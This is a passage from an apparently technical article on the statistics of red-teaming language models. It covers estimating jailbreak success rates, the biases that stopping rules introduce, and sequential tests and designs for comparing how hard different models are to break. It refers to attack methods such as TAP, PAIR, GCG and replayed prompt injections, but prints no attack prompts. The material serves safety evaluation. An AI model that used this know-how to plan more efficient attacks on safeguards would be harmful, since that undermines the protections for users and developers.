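Testers must also fix n in advance. If they stop at the first success, on attempt T, then n = T and c = 1, so the formula reduces to N/T for N up to T. This gives the biased estimate 1/T at N = 1, and for larger N it gives the resampled figure that inflated the early part of the Best-of-N curves.

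### The beta-geometric model

A model of how objectives differ can use stopped runs directly. Suppose each objective's p comes from a Beta distribution with parameters α and β, and attempts on one objective are independent. Averaging the probability of a first success on attempt t over that distribution gives the *beta-geometric* model:

Pr(T = t) = B(α + 1, β + t − 1) / B(α, β)

Pr(T > c) = B(α, β + c) / B(α, β)

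Here B(a, b) is the beta function, the integral of x^(a−1)(1 − x)^(b−1) from 0 to 1. The *likelihood* is the probability of the whole log for given α and β, and it is the product of one factor per objective. An objective that broke on attempt t contributes the first expression, and an objective that testers left unbroken after c attempts contributes the second. The fitted α and β maximize the likelihood.

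Clarice Weinberg and Beth Gladen used this model in 1986 to study how many menstrual cycles couples need to conceive. Couples differ in fertility as objectives differ in difficulty, so the same selection occurs. In the red-team version, the break rate on attempt t among objectives still unbroken is

α / (α + β + t − 1)

The reciprocal of this rate rises by 1/α with each attempt, so testers can check the model by plotting the reciprocals of the observed break rates against attempt number and looking for a straight line.

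The beta-geometric model, fitted to the ten-objective log, has an α of about 0.6 and a β of about 5.7. It gives an ASR@10 of 46%, close to the Kaplan-Meier estimate, and forecasts an ASR@100 of 83%. A model that assigns every objective the same p fits best at 4 successes in 60 attempts, or 6.7%, which gives an ASR@10 of 50% and an ASR@100 of 99.9%. The log is only about 1.1 times as probable under the beta-geometric model as under the single-p model, so ten objectives are too few to show which model is better. The forecast for a persistent attacker therefore depends almost entirely on the analyst's choice of model.

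A larger log can show that the break rate really falls. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* counts first successes at each step of TAP, the tree-search attack. On Fable 5, 247 of the 477 first successes came at the first step. These counts fall even when the break rate is constant, because fewer requests remain unbroken, so the rate at each step has to be calculated by dividing the count by the number of requests still unbroken. If TAP ran on all 7,826 of the study's requests, 97% were still unbroken after the first step, so the break rate itself must have dropped. As with human campaigns, analysts can't tell from a single log whether the easy requests broke first, as the beta-geometric model assumes, or TAP's later prompts were worse.

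### Whether the stopping rule matters

Suppose a log for one objective shows nine failures and then a success. The testers may have planned exactly ten attempts or planned to stop at the first success. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the probability of one success in ten attempts under the first plan is 10p(1 − p)⁹, and the probability of a first success on attempt 10 under the second is p(1 − p)⁹. The factor of 10 does not depend on p, so both likelihoods have the same shape and peak at p = 0.10.

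According to the *likelihood principle*, all the data's evidence about p is in that shape, so both plans should lead to the same conclusion. Bayesian statistics follows this principle. An analyst who starts by treating every p between 0 and 1 as equally plausible ends with an average p of 2/12, or 17%, under either plan. The same cancellation occurs in the Beta model. For a stopped run, the formula that Feng and colleagues fit to fixed-length runs gives the beta-geometric probability multiplied by T, and the extra T doesn't change the best α and β. Some evaluation tools already rely on this reasoning. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), for example, presents a Bayesian tool from the UK AI Security Institute that stops testing an item once its estimate is precise enough.

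Frequentist statisticians reply that a method should be judged by how often it goes wrong over repeated use, which depends on the plan. If p were as high as 30%, a plan to make ten attempts would yield at most one success 15% of the time. A plan to stop at the first success would reach attempt 10 or later only 4% of the time. At the usual 5% threshold, the same log therefore rules out 30% under the second plan but not under the first.

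The Bayesian answer is reliable only if the starting assumption resembles reality. With first-success stopping and a uniform starting assumption, the Bayesian average is 2/(T + 2). Over repeated runs, this estimate averages 27% when the true p is 10%, and 65% when the true p is 90%. These errors cancel across objectives whose p values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, but most p values for a well-defended model are small. The beta-geometric model reduces the problem by estimating the spread of p values from the log. With many objectives, its fit approaches the truth under either a Bayesian or a frequentist approach, provided that the Beta shape is right.

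To calculate how often a method errs, frequentists need the stopping rule, including what testers would have done after results that never occurred. Analysts using likelihood methods can ignore the rule only if every decision depended on information that the log contains and the statistical model uses. If testers abandoned an objective because a response sounded firm, the decision carries information about p. A likelihood based only on successes and failures would then give a wrong estimate for model A, for the same reason Kaplan-Meier does. Nguyen and colleagues recommend keeping every prompt and response in order, including failed calls and retries, along with the scores and decisions that caused testers to stop. Both frequentist and likelihood analysts can use such a log, especially if testers write down their stopping rule before they start.

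Feng and colleagues tested part of this problem with SABER, their method for forecasting from a fitted Beta distribution. They gave each objective a random number of attempts between 1 and twice the intended average. With an average of 50 attempts per objective on GPT-4.1 mini, SABER's forecasts of ASR@200 were off by an average of 2.5 percentage points across three attacks and two graders, compared with 13.8 for the baseline.

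The test used random numbers of attempts, which are unrelated to an objective's difficulty, so it does not show what happens when testers decide when to stop based on results or hunches. If they stop at the first success, the fit remains valid in theory, but each objective supplies at most one success and the forecasts may be much less precise. If they abandon objectives that look hard, the fit itself may be wrong. Feng and colleagues have 10,000 recorded attempts for every objective, so they could test both cases without querying a model again, by cutting the logs where a real or simulated tester would have stopped.

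### Bounds for a single request

A developer may want a warning about one new prompt rather than a curve for a whole set. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, predict a probable lower bound on the number of attempts needed to get an unsafe response to a given prompt. They use *conformal prediction*, a family of methods that adjust predictions according to how often they fail on held-out data. With a 90% target, the first unsafe response should come no earlier than the predicted bound for at least 90% of new prompts. If the bound were 50 for every prompt, at most 10% of prompts would produce an unsafe response within the first 49 attempts.

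The method has four steps:

1. Train a model to predict, from a prompt's text, how many attempts it will withstand.
2. Take a separate set of calibration prompts and decide at random which ones to sample. Each has a known probability of selection and a cap based on its prediction, and sampling ends at the first unsafe response.
3. Count how often an unsafe response came before the predicted bound, weighting each selected prompt by one over its probability of selection. A prompt with a one-in-four chance counts four times, to stand in for similar prompts that the draw left out.
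4. Choose the highest set of bounds for which the weighted failure rate stays within 10%.

The guarantee holds even if the prediction model is poor or the attempts on a prompt depend on one another. But the new prompts must come from the same population as the calibration prompts, and testers must set each cap before they see any response. They may stop at a success, but extending promising runs or cutting hopeless ones short would make the weights incorrect.

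The formal guarantee can be well below the 90% target. Coverage may fall short by as much as

√[(2γ² + 5) ln(1/δ) / n]

where n is the number of calibration prompts, γ is a limit on the weights, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails altogether. With δ = 5% and every prompt selected, so that γ = 1, the shortfall is up to 3 percentage points for 20,000 prompts. For 160 prompts, about as many as the HarmBench set used in the Best-of-N experiment, it is up to 36 points, and a promise of 54% coverage has little value.

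Davidov and colleagues tested the method by having a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, complete 99,442 sentence openings and using a classifier to mark toxic completions. Coverage stayed close to 90% at every budget and varied little between runs. The uncalibrated predictions gave bounds that were too low to be informative, and a simpler way of setting caps gave invalid bounds when the budget was small. Training the prediction model took 500 responses to each of about 50,000 prompts, or 25 million of the roughly 30 million responses in the experiment. The experiment measured accidental toxicity, so the results don't show how well the method would predict resistance to an attacker. The 90% coverage is an average across prompts and may not hold for a subgroup, such as the prompts with the highest bounds.

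Feldman and Romano's *How Many Iterations to Jailbreak?* (May 2026) studies dynamic budget allocation for multi-turn evaluations, where attackers change their approach as they go and testers want to adjust the budget in response. In general, testers can base the budget on earlier responses and still correct the estimate if each run has a known chance of continuing. Suppose the testers of model A continue with a random one in ten of the hard objectives instead of abandoning them all. If each of these counts ten times, the weighted estimate of ASR@10 equals the true 54.7% on average. It varies more than an estimate from complete runs because a few objectives receive most of the weight.

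*How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Lotan, Feldman and Romano, November 2026) extends the approach to tasks that arrive one after another, and lets the budget for each task depend on the results of all earlier tasks. The method predicts an upper bound on the number of steps an AI agent needs to succeed. It raises later bounds when the error signal is above target and lowers them when it is below. It runs each task up to its bound with a known probability and otherwise skips the task.

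The method records a predicted error for each skipped task and corrects for these predictions on the tasks that run. Suppose a task has a one-in-four chance of running and a predicted 20% chance of exceeding its bound. The method records an error of 0.2 if it skips the task, −0.6 if the task runs and succeeds within the bound, and 3.4 if it runs and exceeds the bound. The average recorded error is then 0.75 × 0.2 − 0.25 × 0.6 = 0 for a task that would succeed within the bound, and 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 3.4 = 1 for a task that would exceed it. Both averages are correct even if the 20% prediction was wrong.

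Lotan and colleagues prove that average coverage over a fixed number of tasks is at least the target minus a remainder, and that expected use stays within the budget. With 1,000 tasks and 95% confidence, the part of the remainder that allows for chance is 8 percentage points if every task runs, and 25 if the probability of running can be as low as 10%. In tests on coding and document retrieval, coverage was much better than this worst case and close to the 90% target, while the uncorrected predictions fell short and a simpler correction gave needlessly high bounds. None of the tests involved attacks. The method also allows the budget to be adjusted in response to earlier tasks, but not in response to what happens during a task, as when a red-teamer gives up halfway through an objective.

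### Summaries of effort

Some researchers reduce the whole curve to one number that reflects how hard the attacker had to work. The simplest is the average number of calls to the target model. He and colleagues count an objective that breaks on call b as b calls and an unbroken one as the full cap B. This average equals the area above the success curve:

average calls = (1 − ASR@0) + (1 − ASR@1) + … + (1 − ASR@(B − 1))

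where ASR@0 is zero. It therefore depends on the cap and can reverse a ranking. With a cap of 10, model A takes 5.8 attempts on average and model B, on which every objective has p = 0.05, takes 8.0. With a cap of 100, A takes 32.7 and B takes 19.9.

Failed objectives can account for most of the average number of calls per objective. In the tests by He and colleagues, the random variation attack on GPT-4o used 64.2 calls on average, with a cap of 100. The 45.5% of objectives on which it failed used all 100 calls and contributed 45.5 calls to that average, while the successful ones took about 34 calls each. Another attack never succeeded on one of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, so its average was the cap of 100 calls. A team that abandons every objective after five failures will instead report a low average. For this reason, He and colleagues don't report this average for attacks that run out of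 templates before the cap.

A report can instead give the number of attempts needed to break a stated share of objectives. Feng and colleagues used 200 attempts per objective to forecast this number for a 95% success rate. In three examples they predicted 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the measured numbers were 484, 320 and 223. These errors of 4% to 19% are large compared with SABER's errors in success rates because the curve is nearly flat around 95%, so a small error in the predicted success rate produces a large error in the predicted number of attempts.

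*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measures attack effort in floating-point operations instead of attempts. It plots success against the average computation spent so far, including that used by any attacker model and the grader. It also reports the computation needed to reach 50% success, so that attacks using very different amounts of computation can be compared on one scale. The table shows these results, in trillions of operations, for versions of an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model from three successive training stages, using HarmBench objectives and up to ten steps per objective.

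| Training stage | Iterative rewriting: success | Iterative rewriting: computation to 50% | Fixed templates: success | Fixed templates: computation to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 42% | not reached | 50% | 52.4 |
| Preference training | 75% | 79.9 | 67% | 40.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 79% | 72.4 | 90% | 25.7 |

The later stages made the model easier to break by both measures. Ehghaghi and colleagues write "infinity" where success did not reach 50% within ten steps, but these results are censored, and success might have reached 50% with more steps. In the first row, templates succeeded on almost exactly 50% of objectives, so slightly fewer successes would have changed 52.4 to infinity.

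The computation an attack needs also depends on the size of the target model. Under GCG, the gradient-based attack, reaching 50% success took 20 times as much computation on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as on a 0.5-billion-parameter one. The larger model has 14 times as many parameters, and the computation per attack step grows roughly in proportion, so most of the increase comes from running a bigger model rather than from stronger refusals. An attacker who uses a hosted service pays the provider's price instead. He and colleagues count calls to the attacker's own model separately from calls to the target. In their tests, no attack that relied on an attacker model was the most efficient in both kinds of call.

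Measuring the computation an attack uses can still reveal differences that a single success rate would miss. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that breaking one model took up to about five times as much computation for some categories of harm as for others. A developer could use that result to decide which category's defenses to strengthen first.

Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, keep the success rate but deduct a penalty for each additional call. A success after K extra calls, out of a maximum of N, scores

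1 − 0.2 × (K/N)²

and a failure scores 0. The score depends on the chosen maximum: ten extra calls cost 0.05 if N is 20 but only 0.0005 if N is 200. The penalty can never exceed 0.2, so a model that always breaks on the last permitted call scores 80%. A model on which 79% of objectives break at once and the rest never do scores 79%, and would count as slightly safer.

In the published results, the discount sometimes adds no information. PAIR's success rates on three models fell from 17%, 31% and 60% to 13.6%, 24.8% and 48%, each exactly 0.8 times the original. Menon and Cheng explain that PAIR used all 20 iterations in these runs, so every success received the full penalty, however early it could have come. They recommend publishing the ordinary success rate next to the discounted one, which at least lets readers undo the penalty.

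They justify the penalty on the grounds that each call gives the provider another chance to notice the attack. Testers could include that risk in the calculation by assuming that the provider bans the attacker with probability d after each failed attempt. An attack that would succeed on attempt T then gets that far with probability (1 − d)^(T−1), and averaging this over objectives gives the share that the attacker breaks before a ban. If d is 5%, the attacker breaks 56% of objectives on model A and 51% on model B. If d is 1%, the figures are 75% and 84%, and the ranking reverses. This discount needs no arbitrary maximum, and a provider can estimate d from its own enforcement records.

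## Designs for comparing models when testing is adaptive

Testers who compare two models usually watch the difference between them as results come in, and may stop when it looks convincing. If the models are equally strong, an ordinary significance test at the 5% level will wrongly show a difference 5% of the time, but only if testers run it once. If they repeat the test as data accumulate and stop at the first significant result, the false-positive rate rises to about 14% with five equally spaced tests and about 19% with ten, according to *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (Armitage, McPherson and Rowe, 1969).

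Checking results mostly near the start raises the false-positive rate slightly more than checking at even intervals. In a simulation in *Bayes with No Shame* (2026), a tester checked a fair coin after 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 flips and wrongly found it biased in 16.5% of runs.

The traditional remedy for repeated looks at the data is a stricter significance threshold at each look. McPherson calculated in 1974 that a threshold of 1.07% at each of ten looks keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. He also insisted that researchers fix the number and timing of the looks in advance, which a red team that follows its results on a live dashboard does not do.

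### Tests that allow stopping at any time

Abraham Wald's *sequential probability ratio test*, from the 1940s, lets testers check the evidence after every result. Suppose they try the same attack once on each objective against models A and B. Objectives on which both models comply or both refuse don't help to rank the models, so the testers count only those on which exactly one complies. If the models are equally strong, that model is equally likely to be A or B. The testers want to know whether A is weaker, which here means that A is the one that complies on 70% of the counted objectives.

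The testers keep a running score that starts at 1. An objective that breaks only on A multiplies it by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, and one that breaks only on B multiplies it by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. If the models are equally strong, the average multiplier is 1, so the score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. Its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. If the chance were higher, a gambler who quit on reaching 20 would finish with more than the starting stake on average, which is impossible in a fair game. Fifteen objectives that break only on A and four that break only on B give a score of 20.2, so the testers could stop there and conclude that A is weaker.

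Wald's test also has a lower boundary, where testers stop and conclude that A is not weaker. To limit false positives to 5% and missed differences to 10%, they stop when the score reaches 18 or falls to 0.105. By Wald's approximation, they need about 29 of these objectives on average if A is weaker and 23 if the models are equal. A test with a fixed sample size and the same error rates needs about 50.

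The running score is an example of an *e-value*, which *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) defines as a quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. In the simulation with the fair coin, a test based on e-values had a false-positive rate of 3.1%, even though it was applied after every flip. Bayes factors also compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, but *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of a decade of statistical reform, notes that they are immune to stopping rules only under specific conditions.

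Testers often want to know the size of a difference as well as its direction. A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one after each result, with a 95% chance that every interval in the series contains the true value. Testers can therefore stop whenever they like and report the latest one. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, give a simple formula that applies to differences between −1 and 1:

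average difference ± 1.7 √{[ln ln(2t) + 0.72 ln(10.4/α)] / t}

Here t is the number of objectives tested so far, and α is 5% for a 95% confidence sequence. Suppose that, out of 1,000 objectives, attacks achieve 180 on both models, 120 only on A and 60 only on B. The success rates are 30% and 24%, a difference of 6 percentage points. An ordinary interval for a sample size fixed in advance is 6 ± 2.6 points. The formula gives 6 ± 13.0 points, which is too wide to show which model is weaker.

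The formula is so wide because it allows for the largest variance possible, and Howard and colleagues recommend it only where simplicity is vital. A better method uses the 180 objectives that broke on one model, of which two-thirds broke on A. Let q be the true share that break on A. Testers compare the observed results under each possible q with their average probability over all values of q from 0 to 1, and keep every q for which

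B(121, 61) / [q^120 (1 − q)^60] < 20

where B is the beta function from the beta-geometric model. This gives an interval for q from 55% to 77%, compared with 60% to 74% for a fixed sample. Both exclude 50%, so A is weaker by either method. The freedom to stop at any time makes the interval about 1.7 times as wide. That is typical, since Howard and colleagues report that their better sequences stay within twice the fixed-sample width over a very wide range of sample sizes.

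### What recent work on early stopping found

Researchers have tried these methods on ordinary benchmarks for language models. In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) applied a version with planned looks to stored results from 206 vision-language models. Stopping once a model's score was known to within 2.5 points reduced the testing needed by 80%. In comparisons of 1,000 pairs drawn from the top 50 models, the method usually saved at least 60% of the examples when the true gap was more than 2 points, but pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically needed the whole benchmark.

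The adaptive method separated 76% of the pairs, while a fixed sample of 1,200 examples separated 55%. The adaptive method could use up to 14,400 examples on a close pair, so these percentages don't compare the two methods on the same number of examples. Arviv and colleagues also did not correct for comparing many pairs at once. Ten equally strong models make 45 pairs, so testing each pair at the 5% level would produce about two false differences on average.

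Pilditch tested the UK AI Security Institute's Bayesian stopping tool in nine settings, each with about 200 items and ten repetitions per item. The tool would have saved between 57% and 97% of the trials, and its scores differed from the full results by 0.6 points on average. But in a separate simulation, its nominal 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time.

Red-teamers should also check how such a tool behaves at very low success rates. The target precision in all nine settings was ±2.5 points, which is too coarse to distinguish a success rate of 0.5% from one of 2%. The tool therefore requires an interval one-fifth as wide when the estimated rate is below 1%. None of the nine settings triggered this safeguard, because the lowest score was about 5%, but Pilditch validated the safeguard separately.

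*Pooling Sequential Evidence Across Hypotheses* (2026) used e-values to compare two pairs of small, older language models on a sentence-completion benchmark. It divided the questions into ten groups and scored the first 161 in each. In both comparisons, the larger model was ahead in every group. Because the questions came in random order, these results support a conclusion about the rest of each group, up to 2,627 questions. Red-teamers who start with the objectives that look easiest can't use the same reasoning to generalize to the objectives they haven't tested.

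All these methods correct for the decision to stop, but not for a changing mix of attacks. When success probabilities vary from one attempt to the next, the sequences of Howard and colleagues cover the average probability over the attempts that testers made. In the earlier example, two identical models faced different mixes of the same two attack families, and their pooled rates were 16.4% and 5.6%. The intervals would narrow around those two figures. After about 1,500 attempts per model, even the simple formula, halved for outcomes of 0 or 1, would typically give intervals that no longer overlap, which would be rigorous evidence of a difference between the campaigns but not between the models.

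### Reweighting the attacks

Suppose testers try one attack 90 times and succeed 18 times, and try a second attack 10 times and succeed once. The pooled success rate is 19%. The separate rates are 20% and 10%, so an equal mix of the two attacks would succeed 15% of the time.

*Inverse-probability weighting*, which Davidov and colleagues applied to their calibration prompts, gives the same answer and also works when the allocation changes during a campaign. It divides each success by the probability that the allocation rule would choose that attack at that moment. If the probabilities here were 90% and 10% throughout, an equal mix requires

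[18 × (0.5/0.9) + 1 × (0.5/0.1)] / 100 = (10 + 5)/100 = 15%

The general estimate for attack k after T attempts is

(1/T) × Σ (1 if attempt t used attack k and succeeded, otherwise 0) / (probability of choosing k on attempt t)

Weighting each result by the inverse of the probability that its attack was chosen gives an unbiased estimate, however the allocation rule reacts to earlier results. This removes the downward bias that Nie and colleagues proved for ordinary averages. But every attack must have a nonzero probability of being chosen on every attempt. A greedy rule gives the trailing attack zero probability, and weighting can't make up for results that testers never collected.

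Small probabilities also make the estimate erratic. In the example, a single success supplies 5 of the 15 percentage points. Without it the estimate would be 10%, and with one more it would be 20%. Suppose an attack works 10% of the time and the campaign makes 1,000 attempts in total. The estimate has a standard error of 3 points if the rule gives that attack a tenth of the attempts, but 10 points, as large as the rate itself, if the rule gives it a hundredth.

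Testers can limit this by reserving a minimum share of attempts for random choice. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) does this for benchmark questions. Its method uses other models' results to predict which questions will be most informative, but by default mixes in 5% uniform random choice. The estimate starts from the predicted score and applies the weights only to prediction errors, so good predictions reduce its variance and it stays unbiased even when predictions are bad. The method gave intervals as narrow as those from uniform sampling with as few as one-fifth of the queries.

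That efficiency relies on a large-sample approximation. When Wu and colleagues calculated a simple guaranteed interval for 1,200 queries with the 5% share, it was ±157 percentage points, too wide to provide any information. They expect sharper bounds are possible.

*Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) shows why an unbiased estimate can still have misleading confidence intervals. In its example, an experimenter splits the first half of the trials evenly between two equally good options, then gives the apparent leader 90% of the rest. An option's weighted estimate is precise if the option leads at the halfway point and much noisier if it trails. Over many experiments, the estimates mix these two cases and include more extreme values than a normal distribution would, so the usual margin of error is misleading.

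Their solution reduces the weight of results from attacks that were unlikely to be chosen at the time. In the simplest version, each weighted result is multiplied by the square root of the probability of choosing the attack. A success from an attack with a 1% chance of being chosen then counts 10 times as much as one from an attack that was certain to be chosen, instead of 100 times. Each attempt contributes about the same variance, and the estimate becomes approximately normal in large samples. The method introduces a small bias that disappears as the campaign grows.

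In simulations with three options, intervals based on these weights had roughly the right coverage. Ordinary intervals around the plain averages contained the true value far too rarely when the options were equal or nearly equal. The new method needs known probabilities that don't shrink too fast and a campaign length fixed in advance. For testers who want to stop at any time or who use a rule with no randomness, Hadad and colleagues recommend confidence sequences around the plain average, although these sequences are often wide.

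*Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments* (2026) estimates how much better a learned rule does than a randomised baseline. Comparing with this baseline helps keep the variance stable. Red-teamers could similarly estimate how much an attacker gains by learning, compared with choosing attacks at random.

*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) combines weighting with confidence sequences so that testers can choose adaptively and stop at any time. On synthetic benchmarks, no selection rule was best everywhere, and uniform sampling was often competitive. One reason is that very small selection probabilities make the interval narrow more slowly, especially in the simpler of the paper's two methods. Adaptive choice may therefore save few tests when the only aim is to estimate a rate.

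These formulas don't apply to human testers' choices, because the probability that a tester will choose a given attack is unknown. Testers can still let a program draw one attempt in five at random from all combinations of attack and objective, including objectives already broken. In a campaign of 1,000 attempts, 200 would be random, and testers could choose the other 800 freely. The unweighted success rate of the random attempts would be an unbiased estimate of the success rate with every combination weighted equally. If that rate were 15%, its standard error would be 2.5 percentage points.

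Weighting assumes that an attack's success rate stays constant throughout the campaign. If testers improve an attack along the way, its first and last attempts are effectively different attacks. Weighting single attempts also can't recover ASR@N for an attacker who learns, because that rate depends on the order of the attempts in a whole run.

### Retesting attacks on fresh attempts

Testers can avoid most of these corrections by collecting new data. After choosing attacks adaptively, they discard the results from that search and measure the chosen attacks in a fixed number of fresh attempts. Nie and colleagues point out that a separate, non-adaptive sample gives unbiased averages. Their correction, which is based on how the algorithm selected its data, is for analysts who have only the original log.

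One fresh attempt per attack is too few to tell a reliable attack from a lucky one. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) generated ten responses to each attack prompt and graded them from 0 to 1. For nearly one prompt in five, the grades included both a 0 and a 1. Testers should also complete all planned repeats, since stopping at the first success would bring back the bias they are trying to remove.

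When attempts are repeated, evaluators must choose what counts as success. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts an objective as broken only if all k attempts succeed, which measures how reliable an attack is. This rule can reverse a ranking based on ASR@N. In the earlier example, three attempts in a row succeed on 6.3% of objectives on model A and 0.01% on model B, so A is easier to break by this measure, but B is easier to break when one success within 100 attempts is enough. The stricter rule is appropriate when an attacker needs an attack to work every time, and ASR@N is appropriate when the attacker needs only one harmful answer.

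### One frozen attack set

The simplest way to compare models is to run the same attacks on all of them, without adapting the attacks to any results. This works best for comparing successive versions of one model, when the developer wants to detect a small change and rerun the test later. Testers can then compare results objective by objective. In the example with 1,000 objectives, this pairing gives a standard error of 1.3 points for the difference between two models, compared with 2.0 points for two separate sets of 1,000. Pairing therefore reduces the standard error more than doubling the number of objectives would.

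The result still depends on which attacks are in the set. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models*, which also covers Fable 5.1, reports that one-shot persuasion attacks succeeded on 7.63% of attempts against Fable 5.1, 3.00% against Opus 4.8 and 0.42% against Fable 5. With adaptive tree search, the three models' rates were between 5.0% and 8.8%. A frozen set made mostly of persuasion attacks would therefore make Fable 5.1 look about 18 times as easy to break as Fable 5, although the rates for any two of the models differ by less than a factor of two under tree search.

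Frozen attack sets also become less informative over time, because passing an old set shows only that a model resists old attacks. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), which automatically rebuilds published attacks and runs them on ten models, warns that small or outdated sets miss weaknesses that only newer methods reveal. Developers may also train their models to refuse the attacks in a public set.

Many frozen sets consist of attacks that worked on some model, and this selection affects the comparison. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) replayed 2,679 successful attacks from a public competition on all 13 competition models and two others. Success rates were much higher than in the competition because the replayed set left out every failed attempt. Many of the attacks did not work reliably even on the model they were found on. Attacks found on robust models transferred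 far better than those found on vulnerable ones, which mostly worked on other vulnerable models.

One correction is to exclude the attacks found on the model under test, as Jain and colleagues did in one of their replays of attacks on AI agents. This avoids penalising a model for its own known weaknesses, but it creates a different imbalance. If testers compare only a robust model with a vulnerable one, each model faces only the attacks found on the other. The attacks found on the robust model are stronger, so the vulnerable model gets the harder test and the gap between them will look larger than it is.

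Taking the attacks from models outside the comparison is fairer. In the competition replay, the two added models, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2, had supplied no attacks, so a comparison between them avoids both problems unless a close relative of one supplied many. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) builds a benchmark that testers can renew in this way, by generating attacks on a group of development models. In a test of one multi-turn attack, success was not noticeably higher on the model where an attack originated than on the other development models, but the agent results show that this doesn't hold generally.

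### The same adaptive procedure on every model

Testers can instead give each model the same attacker, starting knowledge, allocation rule and budget, and begin each campaign from scratch. The models will face different mixes of attacks, but both rates will estimate the same quantity, as Chouldechova and colleagues require. That quantity is the success rate of a specified attacker who learns. This is the best design for measuring how a model would fare against someone who looks for its particular weaknesses. A frozen set of attacks can miss a model's worst flaw because nobody thought to include an attack that exposes it.

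The two campaigns must be separate, because an attacker that remembers what worked on the first model is better informed when it attacks the second. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers on cheaper evaluation, warns that adaptive tests take each model along a different path, which complicates comparison and reproduction. In red-teaming, these different paths are part of what testers want to measure, but they prevent testers from pairing results attempt by attempt.

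The attacker's capability affects the measured gap between target models. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 pairings of attacker and target models. More capable models were better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. For each target, the paper fitted an S-shaped curve relating attack success to the difference in capability.

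On such a curve, two models look most different when the attacker is of middling strength. This holds, for example, when one model is one unit harder to break than the other on the fit's log-odds scale.

| Attacker | Success on easier model | Success on harder model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 90% | 77% | 13 points |
| Middling | 50% | 27% | 23 points |
| Weak | 5% | 2% | 3 points |

The models are the same in all three rows. A weak attacker might lead testers to conclude that both are safe, and an even stronger one would break nearly everything on both. A pilot test can show whether an attacker is too weak or too strong to distinguish the models. Results from several attackers are more informative than results from one.

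Human teams also differ in strength, so if one team attacks model A and another attacks model B, a difference in results may come from the teams rather than the models. It is better for each team to attack both models, with half of the teams starting on A and half on B. If one team breaks 40% of objectives on either model and another breaks 20%, testing one model each would show a 20-point difference between equally vulnerable models. If both teams attack both models, each model averages 30%. Splitting the starting order cancels the effect of practice, provided that teams learn as much from A as from B. Using different objectives for the second model prevents testers from repeating answers they have already found.

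### Adaptive search, then fixed measurement

In a third design, testers first search adaptively for attacks on each model, with the same budget for each. They then freeze the attack or attack policy selected for each model and run it on new objectives, with the same number of attempts per objective. This design suits developers who need a precise rate for a capable attacker. Testers can exploit each model's weaknesses during the search, and the measurement is still free of optional stopping, adaptive allocation and the winner's curse.

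Only attacks that work across objectives can move to the second phase. An attack text written for one request does not address another, so testers would have to freeze the method that produced the text. If that method learns during an attack, they can let it adapt within each new objective, but they must erase what it learned before starting the next, so that they use the same attacker for every objective.

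The measured rate also leaves out how many attempts the search took. Testers might find a weakness in one model after 50 attempts and in another after 5,000, yet both models could score 60% in the second phase. Reports should therefore include the number of search attempts. A search that finds nothing should count as a failure for that attacker. If testers measure only the successful searches, a model that resisted most searches will be judged on the few that succeeded.

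Testers can cross-check the results by running every frozen attack on every model. If attacks found on A fail on B and attacks found on B fail on A, the models have different weaknesses, and a single shared set would have favoured whichever model supplied fewer attacks. For ranking unrelated models, the third design is usually the most convincing, because it doesn't assume in advance which attacks matter or treat search results as measurements. It is also the most expensive, because outcomes vary from one search to the next, so each search has to be repeated.

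### Repeating whole campaigns

In an adaptive campaign, early luck affects later attempts. Hadad and colleagues describe bandit experiments with several equally good options, where the algorithm may settle on one by chance and give it nearly all the trials. No single run then looks like the average run. Luck matters more when the options are unequal. Shukla and colleagues constructed an unlucky case in which two ways of choosing an attack from the same practice data ended at 5% and 67%.

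Suppose five out of six campaigns settle on an attack that works 20% of the time, and the sixth settles on one that works 2% of the time. Treating attempts as independent gives a campaign at 20% a standard error of 1.3 points after 1,000 attempts. But results vary between campaigns with a standard deviation of 6.7 points, so that standard error is about five times too small. Running 10,000 attempts in the same campaign would shrink the standard error further but leave the real uncertainty almost unchanged.

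Only repeated campaigns can measure this variation. Each repeat needs a fresh random seed, an empty memory and a new order of objectives, and human campaigns need new testers. If all the repeats use the same objectives, the spread in their results reflects chance in the search but not in the choice of objectives, which testers must also account for to generalise to other requests.

The five Thompson sampling runs in *Budgeted Attack Scheduling* varied by 8 points for one defence, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3.4 points if the results are normally distributed. With that much variation, a gap of up to 10 points between two equally strong models would be unremarkable if each model had only one campaign. With five campaigns on each, a gap of more than about 5 points would be significant at the 5% level. These numbers are a guide for planning, because a standard deviation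 estimated from five runs is rough.

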